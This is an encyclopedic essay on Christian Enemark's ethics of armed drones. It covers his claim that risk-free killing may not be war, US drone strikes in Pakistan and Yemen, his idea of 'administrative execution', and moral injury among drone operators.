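# Christian Enemark on the ethics of armed drones and autonomous weapons

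## Enemark's career and the drone operator who runs no physical risk

Christian Enemark is Professor of International Relations at the University of Southampton in England. He studies the ethics of war and has written since 2011 about armed drones, uncrewed aircraft that governments use to watch and sometimes kill people. Throughout this work, he argues that people should decide what kind of violence a drone strike is before judging it, because different acts are permissible in war, policing and punishment, and he doubts that a strike is an act of war if the person who fires the missile runs no physical risk.

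Enemark took degrees in politics and law at the University of Sydney and a doctorate at the Australian National University, according to the Royal Australian Air Force, which hosted a seminar he gave. He was a Reader at Aberystwyth University in Wales before he moved to Southampton. The University of Southampton lists four books that he wrote alone. *Disease and Security* (2007), his first, and *Biosecurity Dilemmas* (2017) treat disease as a security problem. *Armed Drones and the Ethics of War* (2013) and *Moralities of Drone Violence* (2023) are about drones. His current book project concerns human-like robots in war.

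The 2023 book came out of DRONETHICS, a project led by Enemark and funded by the European Research Council from 2018 to 2023. The project started from the premise that just war theory, the usual standard for judging wars, does not fit every drone strike, and aimed to work out what should supplement or replace it. Enemark was joined by two postdoctoral researchers, Lindsay Clark, who works on gender and drone warfare, and Thompson Chengeta, who works on the law of autonomous weapons. *Emergent Ethics of Drone Violence*, the final report in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, states that the team submitted eleven articles, eight chapters, two books, an edited volume and two policy papers to publishers. The edited volume, *Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2021), grew out of a workshop of fourteen people in Southampton. A second workshop, in London in 2022, brought in non-governmental organisations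 to discuss a code of ethics for armed drones.

Enemark has since written about Ukrainian drone attacks inside Russia, in "Returning the War to Russia: Drones and Discrimination in the Defense of Ukraine" (*Ethics & International Affairs*, 2024, volume 38, issue 1, pages 54–63). He argued that Ukraine's cause is just, but that this does not reduce Russian civilians' immunity from attack. According to Braun's summary of the article in *Introduction*, he also warned that attacks on Russian cities would do little or nothing for Ukraine's defence and might harm it. The University of Southampton also lists a 2025 article by Enemark in the *Journal of Military Ethics* (volume 24, issue 1, pages 4–20).

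### Classify first, then judge

Just war theory, a tradition of Christian origin that is now largely secular, has two parts. *Jus ad bellum* governs the decision to go to war. The state must have a just cause, such as self-defence, and the proper authority must make the decision. Success must be reasonably likely, the damage must not outweigh the wrong to be put right, and war must be a last resort. *Jus in bello* governs the fighting. Soldiers may target combatants but not civilians (discrimination), and the civilian harm they expect to cause must not be excessive relative to the military gain (proportionality). On the orthodox view, the two parts are independent, so a soldier can fight justly in an unjust war.

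The rules of war are more permissive than the rules for police. A soldier may kill someone for belonging to the enemy's forces, whereas a police officer may shoot someone only because of what that person is doing. A government that wants the wider permission therefore has a reason to call its use of force "war".

Enemark opens his 2023 book with the killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, which shows that judgments of a drone strike can depend on how it is classified. An American drone killed Soleimani and nine other people near Baghdad airport in January 2020. The US Defense Department described a defensive action against a man who was planning attacks. President Trump spoke of saving American lives and also of delivering "American justice", which sounds like punishment. Iraq's prime minister called the killing an assassination. Agnès Callamard, the United Nations expert on extrajudicial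 executions, doubted that the law of war was the right standard, since neither the United States nor Iran appeared to think they were at war. She applied human rights law instead and found the killing arbitrary.

Enemark wants to classify violence before judging it morally. He rejects "assassination" as a classification because the word already condemns the act. The historian Avi Shlaim likewise combined classification with condemnation when he denied that Israel's 2008 operation in Gaza was a war and called it a one-sided massacre. Enemark would prefer that a critic first classify the operation, for example as a war, and then argue that it was unjust. He uses "drone violence" as a neutral term for the same reason. He defines an armed drone narrowly, as a reusable aircraft that carries no human operator, has at least one weapon on board, and has the sensors and communications to direct it.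 This definition excludes missiles, "kamikaze" drones that crash into their targets, and unarmed drones that find targets for other weapons.

Enemark organises his 2023 book around four concepts of drone violence. The first two, warfare and violent law enforcement (either policing or punishing wrongdoers), describe what a drone is used for. The other two describe how it is used, so the concepts overlap. Drone violence is "tele-intimate" when an operator kills from far away after watching the victim closely by camera, and here Enemark's concern is the moral injury that the operator may suffer. It is "devolved" when artificial intelligence takes over functions that people used to perform.

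The philosopher Jeff McMahan rejects the starting point. He thinks one morality covers all killing, in war and out of it, and that what matters is always who is in the right. A pedestrian may fight off a robber, but the robber may not fight back, and the same holds for just and unjust soldiers. Enemark answers that in war it is seldom so clear who is in the wrong, because each side claims that its cause is just. He cites the just war theorist Michael Walzer for the view that war lumps individuals together and leaves no room to weigh the moral standing of each. This is a good reason to give soldiers on both sides the same rules, but a weaker reason to think that war has a separate morality. McMahan can accept the practical difficulty without giving up his view, and he has done so by distinguishing the laws that war needs from the deeper morality of killing in it.

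### Why risk-free killing might not be war

*Armed Drones and the Ethics of War* opens with the killing of Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, in South Waziristan, north-west Pakistan, in August 2009. Mehsud was lying on a rooftop with an intravenous drip in his arm when two Hellfire missiles killed him and eleven other people. The person who released the missiles probably sat at the headquarters of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), almost 7,000 miles away, in front of three screens and something like a joystick. Nobody on the roof could have harmed that person. Enemark asks of such a case "whether war is going on at all".

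Enemark argues that war is by nature a contest, an idea he takes from Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian general. Clausewitz called war "nothing but a duel on an extensive scale" and compared it to two wrestlers, each trying to force the other to submit. He added that a living power acting on an inanimate mass would not be making war. On Enemark's reading, a contest exposes both parties to some danger, though the fight need not be fair. A drone operator on American soil faces no danger from the target or any other part of the work. The strike is therefore hard to see as war, and if it is not war, the permissions that apply in war cannot justify it. The legal scholar Paul Kahn made a similar argument in 2002, that warfare without mutual risk is not warfare.

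Enemark thinks the United States has drifted from heroic towards "post-heroic" war, in which leaders prefer to manage distant dangers from the air and keep their own people out of harm's way. Drones suit that preference, which is why he finds them both politically desirable and morally worrisome. In some respects he welcomes them as an ethically superior way to fight, but he expects their continued use to bring more problems than solutions.

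The other half of the case is about soldiers' virtue. In a short statement for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Enemark described a warriors' "bargain" in which only someone prepared to die may exercise the licence to kill. Courage has separated warriors from other killers for millennia, and drone operators need no physical courage. He called them "disembodied warriors", with minds at war and bodies safe at home, and concluded that their moral status is diminished. The ethicist Matthew Beard wrote in the Lowy Institute's *Are drone pilots warriors* that, as a consequence, drone operators cannot fall back on the thought that it was "me or them", as soldiers on the battlefield can.

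One objection is that soldiers have long killed from safety. Responding to several such cases, Enemark tried to show that each involved some danger. The crews of Cold War nuclear missile silos could expect an enemy strike on the silos. Submarines can sink with all hands. Allied bomber crews in the Second World War had some of the highest casualty rates of any combatants in Europe, and even in NATO's 1999 Kosovo campaign, the standard example of a riskless air war, two Apache helicopters crashed. A submariner who fires a torpedo or a pilot who bombs from a great height may be beyond the enemy's reach, but the sea and the air are themselves dangerous. He suggested that a "scintilla" of physical risk may be enough to make killing warlike.

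This comparison hurts the argument more than it helps. The silo crew and the wartime bomber crew were in danger from an enemy, as a contest requires, whereas a submariner who might drown because a valve fails is in danger from an accident. If risk matters because it shows that two sides are fighting, the risk of an accident does not count, and trawlermen face that risk too. Enemark can include the submariner in the concept of war only by weakening the link between risk and contest that made the argument persuasive.

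Enemark's definition of war is also hard to reconcile with his own rule that war should be defined before any moral judgment is made. In the 2013 book he writes that ethics helps to constitute war as a practice, and the warrior's bargain is a claim about who may kill. He seems to include mutual risk in the concept of war partly because he thinks it gives combatants the right to kill. A reader who doubts that moral claim has less reason to accept the definition.

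### Strawser, whole armies and Ukraine

In a 2010 article, "Moral Predators", the American philosopher Bradley Strawser answered the moral objection to drones by arguing that using them can be a duty. His principle is roughly that anyone who orders another person to do something justified must not expose that person to a deadly risk that doesn't help achieve it. A commander who can send a robot to defuse a bomb should not send a soldier. By the same reasoning, an air force that can carry out a justified strike as well with a drone as with a crewed aircraft must use the drone.

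Enemark can accept nearly all of this. Strawser's duty begins only once the killing is justified, and a chief of police owes it to her officers as much as a general does to his troops, so it cannot be used to determine whether a given strike is war. Their main disagreement is over what justifies killing. For Strawser, as for McMahan, killing is justified by the target's liability, meaning that the target has done or is doing something that forfeits the right not to be attacked. The early Enemark treats the killer's exposure to risk as part of the justification. Strawser's position is stronger here, because it is hard to see how a soldier's right to shoot could improve as the soldier's armour gets thinner. Enemark's view still supports a narrower objection. Ordinary soldiers may kill one another without asking about guilt because each is a threat, and someone who can threaten neither the operator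 nor anybody else nearby does not obviously fall under that permission.

Other critics argue that Enemark should consider the danger to the whole force, not just to drone operators, because it is armies that fight wars. Drone campaigns endanger the ground crews who arm, launch and repair the aircraft at bases abroad, and the spies who collect the intelligence. In late 2009 a suicide bomber killed seven American agents at a CIA base in Afghanistan, apparently in revenge for a drone strike. Enemark replies that the operators, not these people, do the killing. He adds that the model of two opposing armies does not fit a campaign that kills named individuals one at a time.

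The second half of that reply is better than the first. Many people who kill in war are safer than those who supply them, and Clausewitz's wrestlers represent whole armies. Enemark also relies on the collective character of war when he answers McMahan about guilt, so he cannot easily treat war as individual when the question is risk. But if the enemy consists of scattered suspects who cannot hit back at anyone, it is fair to question whether there is an opposing army.

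Drone operators who work near the fighting run physical risks and cannot be called disembodied. In Ukraine, neither side has broken through the other's air defences, as the Council on Foreign Relations explains, and both rely heavily on artillery, missiles and drones. Each side also hunts the other's drone crews. Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, note that Ukrainian pilots work so close to the front that they are at near constant risk of being killed. They add that drone units at forward bases in Afghanistan could also come under mortar fire.

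That does not refute Enemark, but it shows that his argument was more about distance than about drones. Many of the drones in Ukraine are one-way weapons, which his definition excludes. In the 2023 book he accepts that operators of small, short-range drones are often in danger, and that in a war between powerful states long-range missiles might reach operators on distant bases. Oddly, this implies that whether an operator at a console in Nevada is waging war would depend on whether the enemy has intercontinental missiles.

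### Courage without danger

Operators could lack courage and still be at war, so the claim about virtue needs separate treatment. Rebera and Wood offer the fullest recent defence of the operator's virtues. They name Enemark only in lists with other writers and reply instead to Robert Sparrow, Neil Renic and Marcus Schulzke. Sparrow's view of courage is close enough to Enemark's that the reply to Sparrow also applies to Enemark. Sparrow holds that remote pilots have nothing to fear and so no use for courage, and that loyalty, honour and mercy fade along with it.

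Rebera and Wood respond that soldiers' courage was never only about facing physical danger. They cite the psychologist Norman Dixon, a wartime lieutenant, who observed that most men fear death or injury less than disgrace. A drone pilot can fear letting comrades down, or doing wrong, and can overcome that fear. In reply to an earlier, similar argument, Sparrow said that this sort of courage is not especially martial, since anyone might need it at work. Sparrow and Enemark seem right about that, but it may not matter, because a virtue can be worth having in a soldier even if other people need it too.

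A case from 2023 supports Rebera and Wood on mercy. Ukrainian drones hunted a Russian draftee, Ruslan Anitin, up and down his trench until he raised his hands and begged. The pilots suspected a trick, but officers conferred and ordered his capture, and a drone guided him to Ukrainian lines. The pilot who first made contact said he had felt sorry for him. The case counters Sparrow's doubt that a video screen can convey enough of a person to arouse compassion. It is weaker evidence about operators who run no risk, because Ukrainian pilots are in mortal danger, as Rebera and Wood themselves acknowledge.

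They also set aside the question that matters most to Enemark, which is whether some uses of drones reduce risk so far that the fighting becomes illegitimate. Their article deals only with uses that have not gone that far. Enemark shares their main conclusion that people who fight in safety have more time and calmer surroundings in which to think, so others may fairly expect them to get hard decisions right more often.

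### The revision of 2023

In the second chapter of *Moralities of Drone Violence*, Enemark still treats war as a contest, but he now thinks that Kahn's standard was too demanding. It is enough that people on both sides run some physical risk while the violence goes on; opponents need not threaten each other directly, as duellists do. He calls this shared risk mutuality, as opposed to reciprocity, and by this test submariners and high-altitude bomber crews are at war.

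The remote operator still fails this test, so Enemark introduces the idea of vicarious risk. In his view, an operator who is personally safe can take part in war on two conditions. First, people on the ground, whether friendly troops, allies or local civilians, must be in danger, and the operator must be able to share their experience through sympathy from afar. Second, the strike must serve to relieve an immediate danger to them. An operator in the United States who fires on fighters attacking a patrol in Afghanistan is therefore waging war on much the same basis as the patrol.

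This gives a more sensible answer than the 2013 argument did, since it would be strange if the patrol were at war and the aircraft protecting it were not. But the new test no longer measures the operator's risk, because sympathizing with someone in danger does not put the operator in danger. The test depends mainly on its second condition, the rescue of people under threat, which is also the ordinary justification for a police marksman who shoots a hostage-taker. A test that a marksman can pass will not by itself distinguish war from policing, as Enemark needs it to. He has another criterion, that war is a public and political struggle between communities, and his argument may rely on it more than he acknowledges.

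The test may also exclude too much. Suppose two states are fighting a conventional war and a drone operator far from the front destroys an ammunition depot far behind the enemy's lines. Because the depot puts no one in immediate danger, the strike would not count as warfare if the second condition is read strictly, although the same strike by an artillery crew within the enemy's range would.

Where a strike does count as war, Enemark now spends less time on the operator's lack of courage and more on what the operator's safety makes possible. He quotes with approval Strawser's claim that operators with no need to defend themselves should be "more capable, not less, of behaving justly". A member of a British drone crew described watching a man dig behind a building before dawn. A soldier on the ground thought the man was planting a bomb and began to seek permission for a strike. The crew disagreed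 and kept watching, and after an hour there was enough light to see that he was sowing seed.

Because drone crews can see so much, Enemark wants them to meet a higher standard than other soldiers. He thinks they should define targets narrowly, sparing people who raise money for an armed group but never fight. He also wants them to consider more kinds of harm when judging whether a strike is proportionate. Such judgments usually count the dead and injured, but a crew that has watched a man go home to his children knows that the strike will deprive them of a parent, and Enemark wants the crew to weigh that too.

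Enemark also worries that safety makes war easier to start. When the United States sent armed drones to Libya in 2011, President Obama reasoned that the operation did not need Congress's approval, partly because it put no American personnel at risk on the ground. Enemark grants that safety can also make war easier to avoid. In 2019 President Trump called off a strike on Iran that might have killed 150 people, explaining that the American aircraft Iran had shot down was unmanned.

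All of this applies only to strikes that pass the test. A missile strike on someone far from any fighting, with no troops or threatened civilians nearby to protect, does not count as war even under the relaxed definition, and Enemark holds that a state must justify such a strike on other grounds.

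## American drone strikes in Pakistan: war, punishment or force without end

Enemark's doubts about risk-free killing matter most where drones were the main American weapon rather than support for ground troops, and Pakistan was the chief example. By 2014, unofficial counts put CIA drone strikes there at more than 350 since 2004, most of them in the tribal areas along the Afghan border. The United States ran much smaller campaigns in Yemen and Somalia. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised "all necessary and appropriate force" to prevent further terrorism. It let the president decide who the enemy was, and it set no limit on where American forces could strike.

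At first the CIA targeted named people, in what officials called personality strikes. In 2008 President George W. Bush reportedly let the agency also attack people it could not identify but whose behaviour looked suspicious, and President Obama kept this policy. *The enduring problem of 'grey' drone violence* (Enemark, 2021) describes how analysts combined drone video with phone records and voice recordings for these signature strikes. They looked for signs such as transporting weapons, handling explosives or meeting known militants. In 2012 reporters disclosed that the Obama administration in effect counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant, unless intelligence proved him innocent after his death.

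### Neither war nor law enforcement

In a 2014 article, "Drones, Risk, and Perpetual Force", Enemark tried to work out what kind of violence American drone strikes in Pakistan were. He found it hard to see them as war because the operators ran no risk.

The philosopher Tony Coady argued that a target's inability to fight back does not excuse the attacker from the moral standards of war. Enemark replied that it is futile to apply the rules of war to something that is not war. But unless other rules take their place, the people under the drones lose whatever protection the rules of war gave them.

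Enemark gave three reasons why the strikes do not count as law enforcement either, even though one-sided force is normal in law enforcement. A criminal has no right to shoot back at the police, and an executioner runs no risk. First, a state has authority to enforce criminal law on its own territory, and the United States was acting on someone else's. Second, the United States was the intended victim of the people it targeted, so it could not judge them impartially. Third, law enforcement has to aim at arrest and trial. Police may kill a violent suspect to save lives, and some states execute convicts after a trial, but killing is the purpose of a drone strike from the start.

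Only the point about territory bears on how to classify the strikes. An official who is biased and skips the trial can still be punishing someone, though unjustly. Under Enemark's own rule of classifying first, the bias and the missing trial are faults in the strikes as law enforcement, but they do not show that the strikes are something else. He later changed his position roughly along these lines.

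### Force short of war

Some writers think there is a third category. Koch (2024) explains in *Is There a Right to Use Military Force* that Michael Walzer worried human rights rules could leave a state without an effective defence against terrorists whose violence did not amount to war. Walzer suggested that states need a *jus ad vim*, a set of principles for force short of war. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun applied this idea to drones in 2013.

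Enemark objects that they define this force by what it is not. They describe the war it falls short of as "large-scale", "full-scale" or "widespread", which distinguishes large wars from small ones rather than war from something else. He thinks this line is too easy to move. Villagers in Waziristan may see a large campaign where officials in Washington see a small one.

This argument does not fully support his conclusion, because many useful distinctions are matters of degree. The law already relies on one here, since fighting counts as armed conflict only if it is intense and organised. Enemark himself cites that threshold when he explains why the American government could not easily justify its strikes under the law of war. His stronger point is that the state with the drones will usually be the one declaring its own force to be small.

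The philosopher Helen Frowe criticised *jus ad vim* on different grounds, arguing that ordinary just war principles already cover small uses of force. In a 2016 exchange with Frowe, Brunstetter replied that the moral rules are unclear in the area between policing and war. He was deeply troubled by the American government's use of just war language to defend targeted killing. His reply was to Frowe, not Enemark, and it does not supply the definition that Enemark asked for.

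Brunstetter's 2021 book goes further. According to Koch, it requires that limited force carry a reasonably low risk of escalating into war and that states be disposed to "maximal restraint". It also requires them to settle for a "truncated victory", in which the enemy survives but gives up some practice, such as using poison gas. The escalation test does not answer Enemark, because one must already know where war begins to apply it. Truncated victory is more helpful because it gives a state a goal it can reach, after which it can stop using force. Koch doubts that the state would stop, because the drone bases would remain, the surveillance flights would continue, and the next incident could bring another strike.

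### Perpetual force

Enemark had raised much the same worry in 2014, under the name *vis perpetua*, or perpetual force. He thinks people can begin to justify the misery of war only because they expect it to be temporary and to lead to a better peace. A state that intends to go on killing indefinitely cannot justify its killing this way. The wrong lies in the intention, since nobody can know whether a campaign will end. A state need not set an end date, but it has to want an end and be able to conceive of one.

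He looked for this intention in what American presidents said. Bush promised to "rid the world of evil doers", a goal that no army could achieve. In May 2013 Obama conceded that no president could promise the total defeat of terror. He said that the war must end but that the effort to dismantle terrorist organisations must continue. Enemark saw a danger here that the campaign would become risk management. A government that manages risk judges its success by how long it goes without an attack, so there is no point at which it has won.

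Drones make such a campaign easy to sustain. By June 2014 the United States had lost 2,186 military personnel in Afghanistan and 4,411 in Iraq, and Enemark thinks reluctance to lose more was a prominent reason for winding down those wars. Drone operators don't face the same risk, so their families don't have that reason to demand an end to the strikes.

The test of intention is hard to apply, however. Obama said he wanted the war to end, and a government could sincerely hope for peace while it carried on striking for decades. Police use of force is also open-ended, since no police force expects to abolish crime, but Enemark accepts it because strict rules limit what the police may do. This suggests that the lack of limits on drone strikes matters more than how long they continue. If the CIA could kill only to stop an attack already under way, it is hard to see what would be wrong with letting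 it do so indefinitely.

Writers who accept limited force have also addressed this danger. In *But Is It Good Enough?*, Christian Nikolaus Braun (2022) reviewed Brunstetter's book together with one by the historian Samuel Moyn, who warns that limited force may lead to perpetual war. Braun agrees with Brunstetter that such force has a role in maintaining a just world order. He wants to guard against endless war by paying more attention to justice before and after the fighting.

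### Who bears the risk

The rest of the 2014 argument is about people near the target. Enemark borrows the idea of "risk-transfer militarism" from Martin Shaw, a scholar of international relations. Shaw was describing aerial bombing by states that know it will endanger civilians more than other methods would. A drone operator is safe, while bystanders may die because of bad intelligence, a malfunction or the size of the explosion. The Reaper drone can carry 500-pound bombs, which can kill half of the people exposed within about 20 metres. The recommended safe distance for unprotected troops is 500 metres.

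Enemark accepts that an individual operator may take every care to spare civilians, but he objects to the programme as a whole. If it works exactly as intended and, year after year, keeps one side's combatants safe while endangering foreign civilians, he finds it difficult to excuse the civilian deaths as foreseen but unintended.

Whether drones transfer risk from the attacker to bystanders depends on what the United States would have done without them. A crewed jet dropping the same bomb would endanger the same people, and its pilot would have less time to watch and wait. A ground offensive might kill many more. Enemark himself says that a drone campaign can harm fewer civilians than other kinds of violence. Where that is true, drones make both the attacker and bystanders safer, so they don't transfer risk.

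The charge is more convincing if the alternative was a raid by soldiers, like the one that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. A firefight can also kill bystanders, but soldiers can take prisoners and hold their fire at close range. If a raid would have been safer for bystanders, and the government sent a drone only to protect its own troops, it did shift the danger from the troops to the bystanders.

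Often, though, the realistic alternative was to do nothing, since no president would have ordered 350 raids into Pakistan. If drones made possible hundreds of attacks that nobody would have risked soldiers for, the campaign could have endangered many people who would otherwise have been safe, even if each strike was fairly precise. This supports Enemark's complaint that drones make killing too easy, and it does not depend on any transfer of risk.

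In 2016 the US Director of National Intelligence reported that 473 strikes outside war zones over about seven years had killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants. On those numbers, non-combatants were roughly 2 to 5 per cent of the dead. But the percentage depends on whom the government counted as a combatant, and presuming that men of military age were combatants would lower it.

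### Administrative execution

By 2021, in *Drone Violence as Wild Justice*, Enemark had come to treat some strikes as a bad form of law enforcement. One of his examples is the American strike that killed Jamal al-Badawi as he drove alone in Yemen in January 2019. The United States accused al-Badawi of organising the 2000 bombing of the warship USS *Cole* in Yemen, which killed seventeen sailors. A grand jury indicted him in 2003, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest. Apparently no court had approved the killing, but President Trump announced that the military had "delivered justice". Enemark calls this "wild justice", vengeful punishment that disregards legal procedure, and connects it with the lawmen of the American frontier.

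The Obama administration was more orderly. According to press reports, more than a hundred officials met by video each week to review suspects' biographies and recommend whom to kill. They challenged one another's evidence, and a committee chaired by the president then voted. Enemark calls the results "administrative executions". The procedure resembled a trial, but the executive branch acted as prosecutor, jury, judge and executioner. The legal scholar Jochen von Bernstorff had earlier written of an "administrative law of transnational executions" in *Drone Strikes, Terrorism and the Zombie* (2016). He found evidence in a British parliamentary report that Western policy elites had come to accept a new legal regime for targeted killing.

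Obama denied that the strikes were punishments and said they were aimed at people who posed a "continuing and imminent threat". Enemark answers that officials could call a threat continuing only by looking at what the person had already done. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, reportedly compared the United States to a battered spouse, who need not wait for the next blow before acting in self-defence.

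Enemark's inference from this is weak, because past attacks are evidence of future ones, and a government can act on that evidence without wanting to punish anyone. His case is stronger when officials themselves talked of justice, as Trump did about al-Badawi. When Koh was asked how the United States delivers justice to its enemies, he mentioned trials and added, "Drones also deliver."

If the main fault in these killings is the lack of a trial, one remedy is to try the suspect first. In 2021 Enemark thought a "drone court" was worth trying in countries that already have the death penalty. Judges would hold the trial in public, so that the suspect had a chance to surrender, and would make sure he could speak securely to his lawyer. They could authorise a strike only if capture remained infeasible and the strike would harm no bystanders. Enemark thought courts could act quickly enough. American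 officials discussed killing Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen in Yemen, for more than a year before killing him in 2011, and his father had time to ask a judge to forbid it.

In the 2023 book Enemark is more sceptical of a court. He still thinks it would reduce arbitrary killing, but he doubts that the trial of an absent defendant could be fair enough. Even after a fair trial, the state would carry out the sentence with an explosive missile that might kill innocent people nearby, and he writes that this alone could be reason enough to prohibit such strikes. In 2021 he had worried that governments could secretly ignore a prohibition. That is still a problem, but a government willing to ignore a ban could bypass its own court just as easily.

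Lavallée (2021), in *Book review*, approved of the volume containing Enemark's chapter and raised no objection to his argument. She took from it the practical advice that people unsure which rules apply should treat a strike as something other than war, to limit arbitrary killing. This is good advice if the doubt is genuine, because mistakenly applying the rules of war can lead to an innocent person's death. It is less clearly right if waiting also puts innocent people at risk.

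### The Soleimani strike

The killing of Qasem Soleimani also shows what a government can gain by leaving the classification open. If the strike was an act of war, the United States could kill him as an enemy general, but it was doubtful that there was a war. If it was an emergency defence of the public, his rank was irrelevant and the government needed evidence that an attack was close. Enemark notes that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called the threat imminent, while Defense Secretary Mark Esper acknowledged he had seen no specific evidence of danger to American embassies. If it was punishment, the government needed a trial rather than an imminent threat, and there had been no trial.

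When people questioned whether an attack had been imminent, Attorney General William Barr called the concept of imminence "something of a red herring". Trump tweeted that it did not matter because of Soleimani's "horrible past". Officials answered an objection to one justification by switching to another that was also incomplete. Combining incomplete justifications does not make a complete one, because each depends on facts that the others do not establish.

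### Grey violence and the right to life

Signature strikes are harder still to classify. They could not be punishments for particular crimes, because the CIA did not know who the targets were. They were apparently meant to disrupt militants, who have less time to recruit, train and plan attacks when they are busy hiding. Enemark calls this violence "grey" and thinks the American government made it so on purpose. Officials sorted the dead into the wartime categories of combatants and non-combatants, while describing the places where they died as "outside areas of active hostilities".

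Koh had put this in legal terms in 2010, arguing that a state acting in legitimate self-defence need not give its targets any legal process before killing them, even outside an armed conflict. Philip Alston, then the United Nations expert on extrajudicial executions, warned that such thinking blurred the lines between the laws of war, human rights law and the law on force between states. Self-defence may explain why a state can use force across a border, but it does not explain why a particular person there has lost the right not to be killed.

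Several scholars call the strikes terrorism, because people in the tribal areas lived in fear of the drones overhead. Enemark defines terrorism as deliberate violence against civilians for a political purpose, and he finds little evidence that the United States engaged in it. He allows for a possible exception in reported "double-tap" strikes, in which a second missile killed people who had come to help the victims of the first. *Killer Drones, Legal Ethics, and the Inconvenient Referent* takes the opposite view, arguing that the systematic use of flawed targeting methods and the trauma of living under constant drone flights call into question the boundary between intended and foreseeable harm.

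Enemark cannot easily dismiss this, since in 2014 he too doubted that years of predictable deaths were merely foreseen rather than intended. He still has a good reason to reserve the word "terrorism" for deliberate attacks on civilians. Otherwise the word would cover almost any long bombing campaign near a town and would no longer distinguish people who kill civilians on purpose.

Other critics compare the strikes to Britain's bombing of rebellious areas of its empire, such as Mesopotamia (later Iraq) in the 1920s. Enemark accepts that drones have dominated people's lives, but he thinks imperial violence serves to acquire resources and to govern. Britain wanted Mesopotamia's oil and ran its administration, whereas the United States tried neither to exploit Pakistan's tribal areas nor to rule them. He calls American violence there "quasi-imperialistic", meaning that the United States dominates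 the population only thinly and takes no responsibility for its welfare. A state that only sends drones avoids an occupying power's duties to keep order and provide basic services.

The contrast with occupation is useful, but the new label shares some of the fault that Enemark found in *jus ad vim*, because it defines the violence mainly by what it falls short of, in this case imperial rule. His moral conclusion also does not depend on the label, since he condemns the strikes on the ground that everyone has a right to life.

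On necessity, Enemark objects that the government killed people before it had to. Outside war, the police may kill only to stop an immediate danger that they cannot stop any other way. Obama's officials stretched the word "imminent" to cover cases in which they might not get another good chance to act. The legal scholar Rosa Brooks remarked that their definition did not require actual imminence. Killing so early also removes the chance to arrest the suspect or prevent the attack by other peaceful means.

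Enemark also argues that the harm becomes disproportionate as the strikes go on. Most of the people killed were reportedly low-ranking militants, and killing a suspect destroys any intelligence he could have given. Informants may also have denounced personal enemies. These are reasons to doubt the benefits, but Enemark admits that the balance is hard to measure. The length of the campaign is weak evidence by itself that the harm is disproportionate, because if the strikes do prevent attacks, their benefits accumulate too.

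His remaining objection is about distinguishing militants from innocent people. Enemark thinks the government has a duty to take ever greater care, because after years of signature strikes it must know that such strikes will keep killing innocent people. At a minimum, it should count the dead and learn from its mistakes. But in 2019 the Trump administration stopped publishing its estimates of deaths outside war zones, and the targets were too remote for careful investigation on the ground.

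Obama had required "near-certainty" that a strike would not kill or injure civilians, but Enemark argues that a fixed standard is not enough if a government makes no effort to improve on it. A government could meet much of this objection by taking more care in its strikes, but to meet the objection about necessity it would have to stop striking people who pose no immediate danger.

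## Soldiers and police at the controls, and a code of ethics for governments

Before the CIA killed Anwar al-Awlaki in 2011, a US military drone unit had refused the job. Wayne Phelps, a retired Marine Corps officer, reported in *On Killing Remotely* (2021) that the crew thought it illegal to kill an American without a trial. The unit's commander lost the post, and the task passed to the CIA. Enemark thinks the refusal may have spared the crew a serious harm.

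### Killing someone after watching them

Two people operate a large American or British armed drone. The pilot flies it and releases the missile. The sensor operator, in the next seat, controls the cameras and keeps a laser on the target while the missile falls. Most of their work is watching. Before a planned killing, they may watch a man for weeks as he shops for cigarettes, does his laundry and goes to evening prayers. After the strike, they keep the camera on the scene and may have to identify body parts or see his family find him. Enemark calls this tele-intimate violence. The intimacy varies, since a crew defending troops under fire may see the enemy only briefly before shooting.

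In *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* (2019), Enemark used operators' own accounts to answer critics who expected distance to make drone crews callous. One such critic, the United Nations expert Philip Alston, had warned in 2010 of a "playstation mentality" to killing. Scott Swanson, who in October 2001 became the first person to fire a missile from a drone on another continent, wrote thirteen years later that he still remembered a body tossed through the air, and that it had felt nothing like a video game. Such accounts are few, and Enemark accepts that the former operators who speak in public may not be typical.

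He thinks these people risk moral injury, the lasting harm people suffer when they judge that they have done or taken part in a serious wrong. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay brought the idea into the study of soldiers in 1994. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Psychology of Killing with Drones*, a review of Phelps's book, Shay's definition requires a betrayal in a high-stakes situation. The psychologist Brett Litz puts more weight on personal regret and requires only that the person violated a deeply held moral belief. Enemark's view is closer to Litz's, because Enemark is concerned with people who feel they have betrayed themselves.

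Moral injury comes from guilt or shame about what one has done to others, whereas post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) comes from fear for one's own life, so a person can have either without the other. The distinction matters because the medical studies Enemark cites found no unusual level of illness among drone crews. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber found that between 2003 and 2011 American drone pilots had psychological problems at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues studied 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and found symptoms of PTSD in 4.3 per cent, compared with 10 to 18 per cent of personnel returning from deployment.

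Enemark points out that a low rate of PTSD does not imply a low rate of moral injury. He is right, but the PTSD studies do not support his worry either, because they did not measure moral injury. In 2020 medical experts advising the British Ministry of Defence named moral injury as a possible risk for drone operators and recommended more research. Enemark says he wants to highlight the risk, not measure it.

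He gives three reasons to expect it. One is that drone crews see a great deal through their cameras. Dave Grossman argued in *On Killing* that killing gets easier with distance, and that bomber crews in the Second World War could kill civilians because they were so far above them. Enemark replies that distance helped those crews only because they could not see their victims. Hernando Ortega, an Air Force medical officer, said that familiarity with a target's daily life "makes it a little difficult to pull the trigger".

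Another reason is that drone operators commute. An operator at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada can kill someone during a shift and be home in the suburbs of Las Vegas that evening. Soldiers abroad live for months among comrades doing the same work, while the operator returns every day to a place where killing is forbidden and has less time to talk about the killing with colleagues.

The third reason is the operator's physical safety. Brandon Bryant, an American sensor operator from 2007 to 2011, helped track five men who were carrying explosives through Afghanistan. The crew waited until the men were asleep and then killed them. Bryant later called this "cowardly murder" and described his trouble as moral injury, not PTSD. Enemark's earlier argument about the warrior's bargain works better here than it did as a definition of war. A soldier who believes personal risk gives him the right to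 kill may feel like a murderer when he kills in safety, whether or not that belief is correct.

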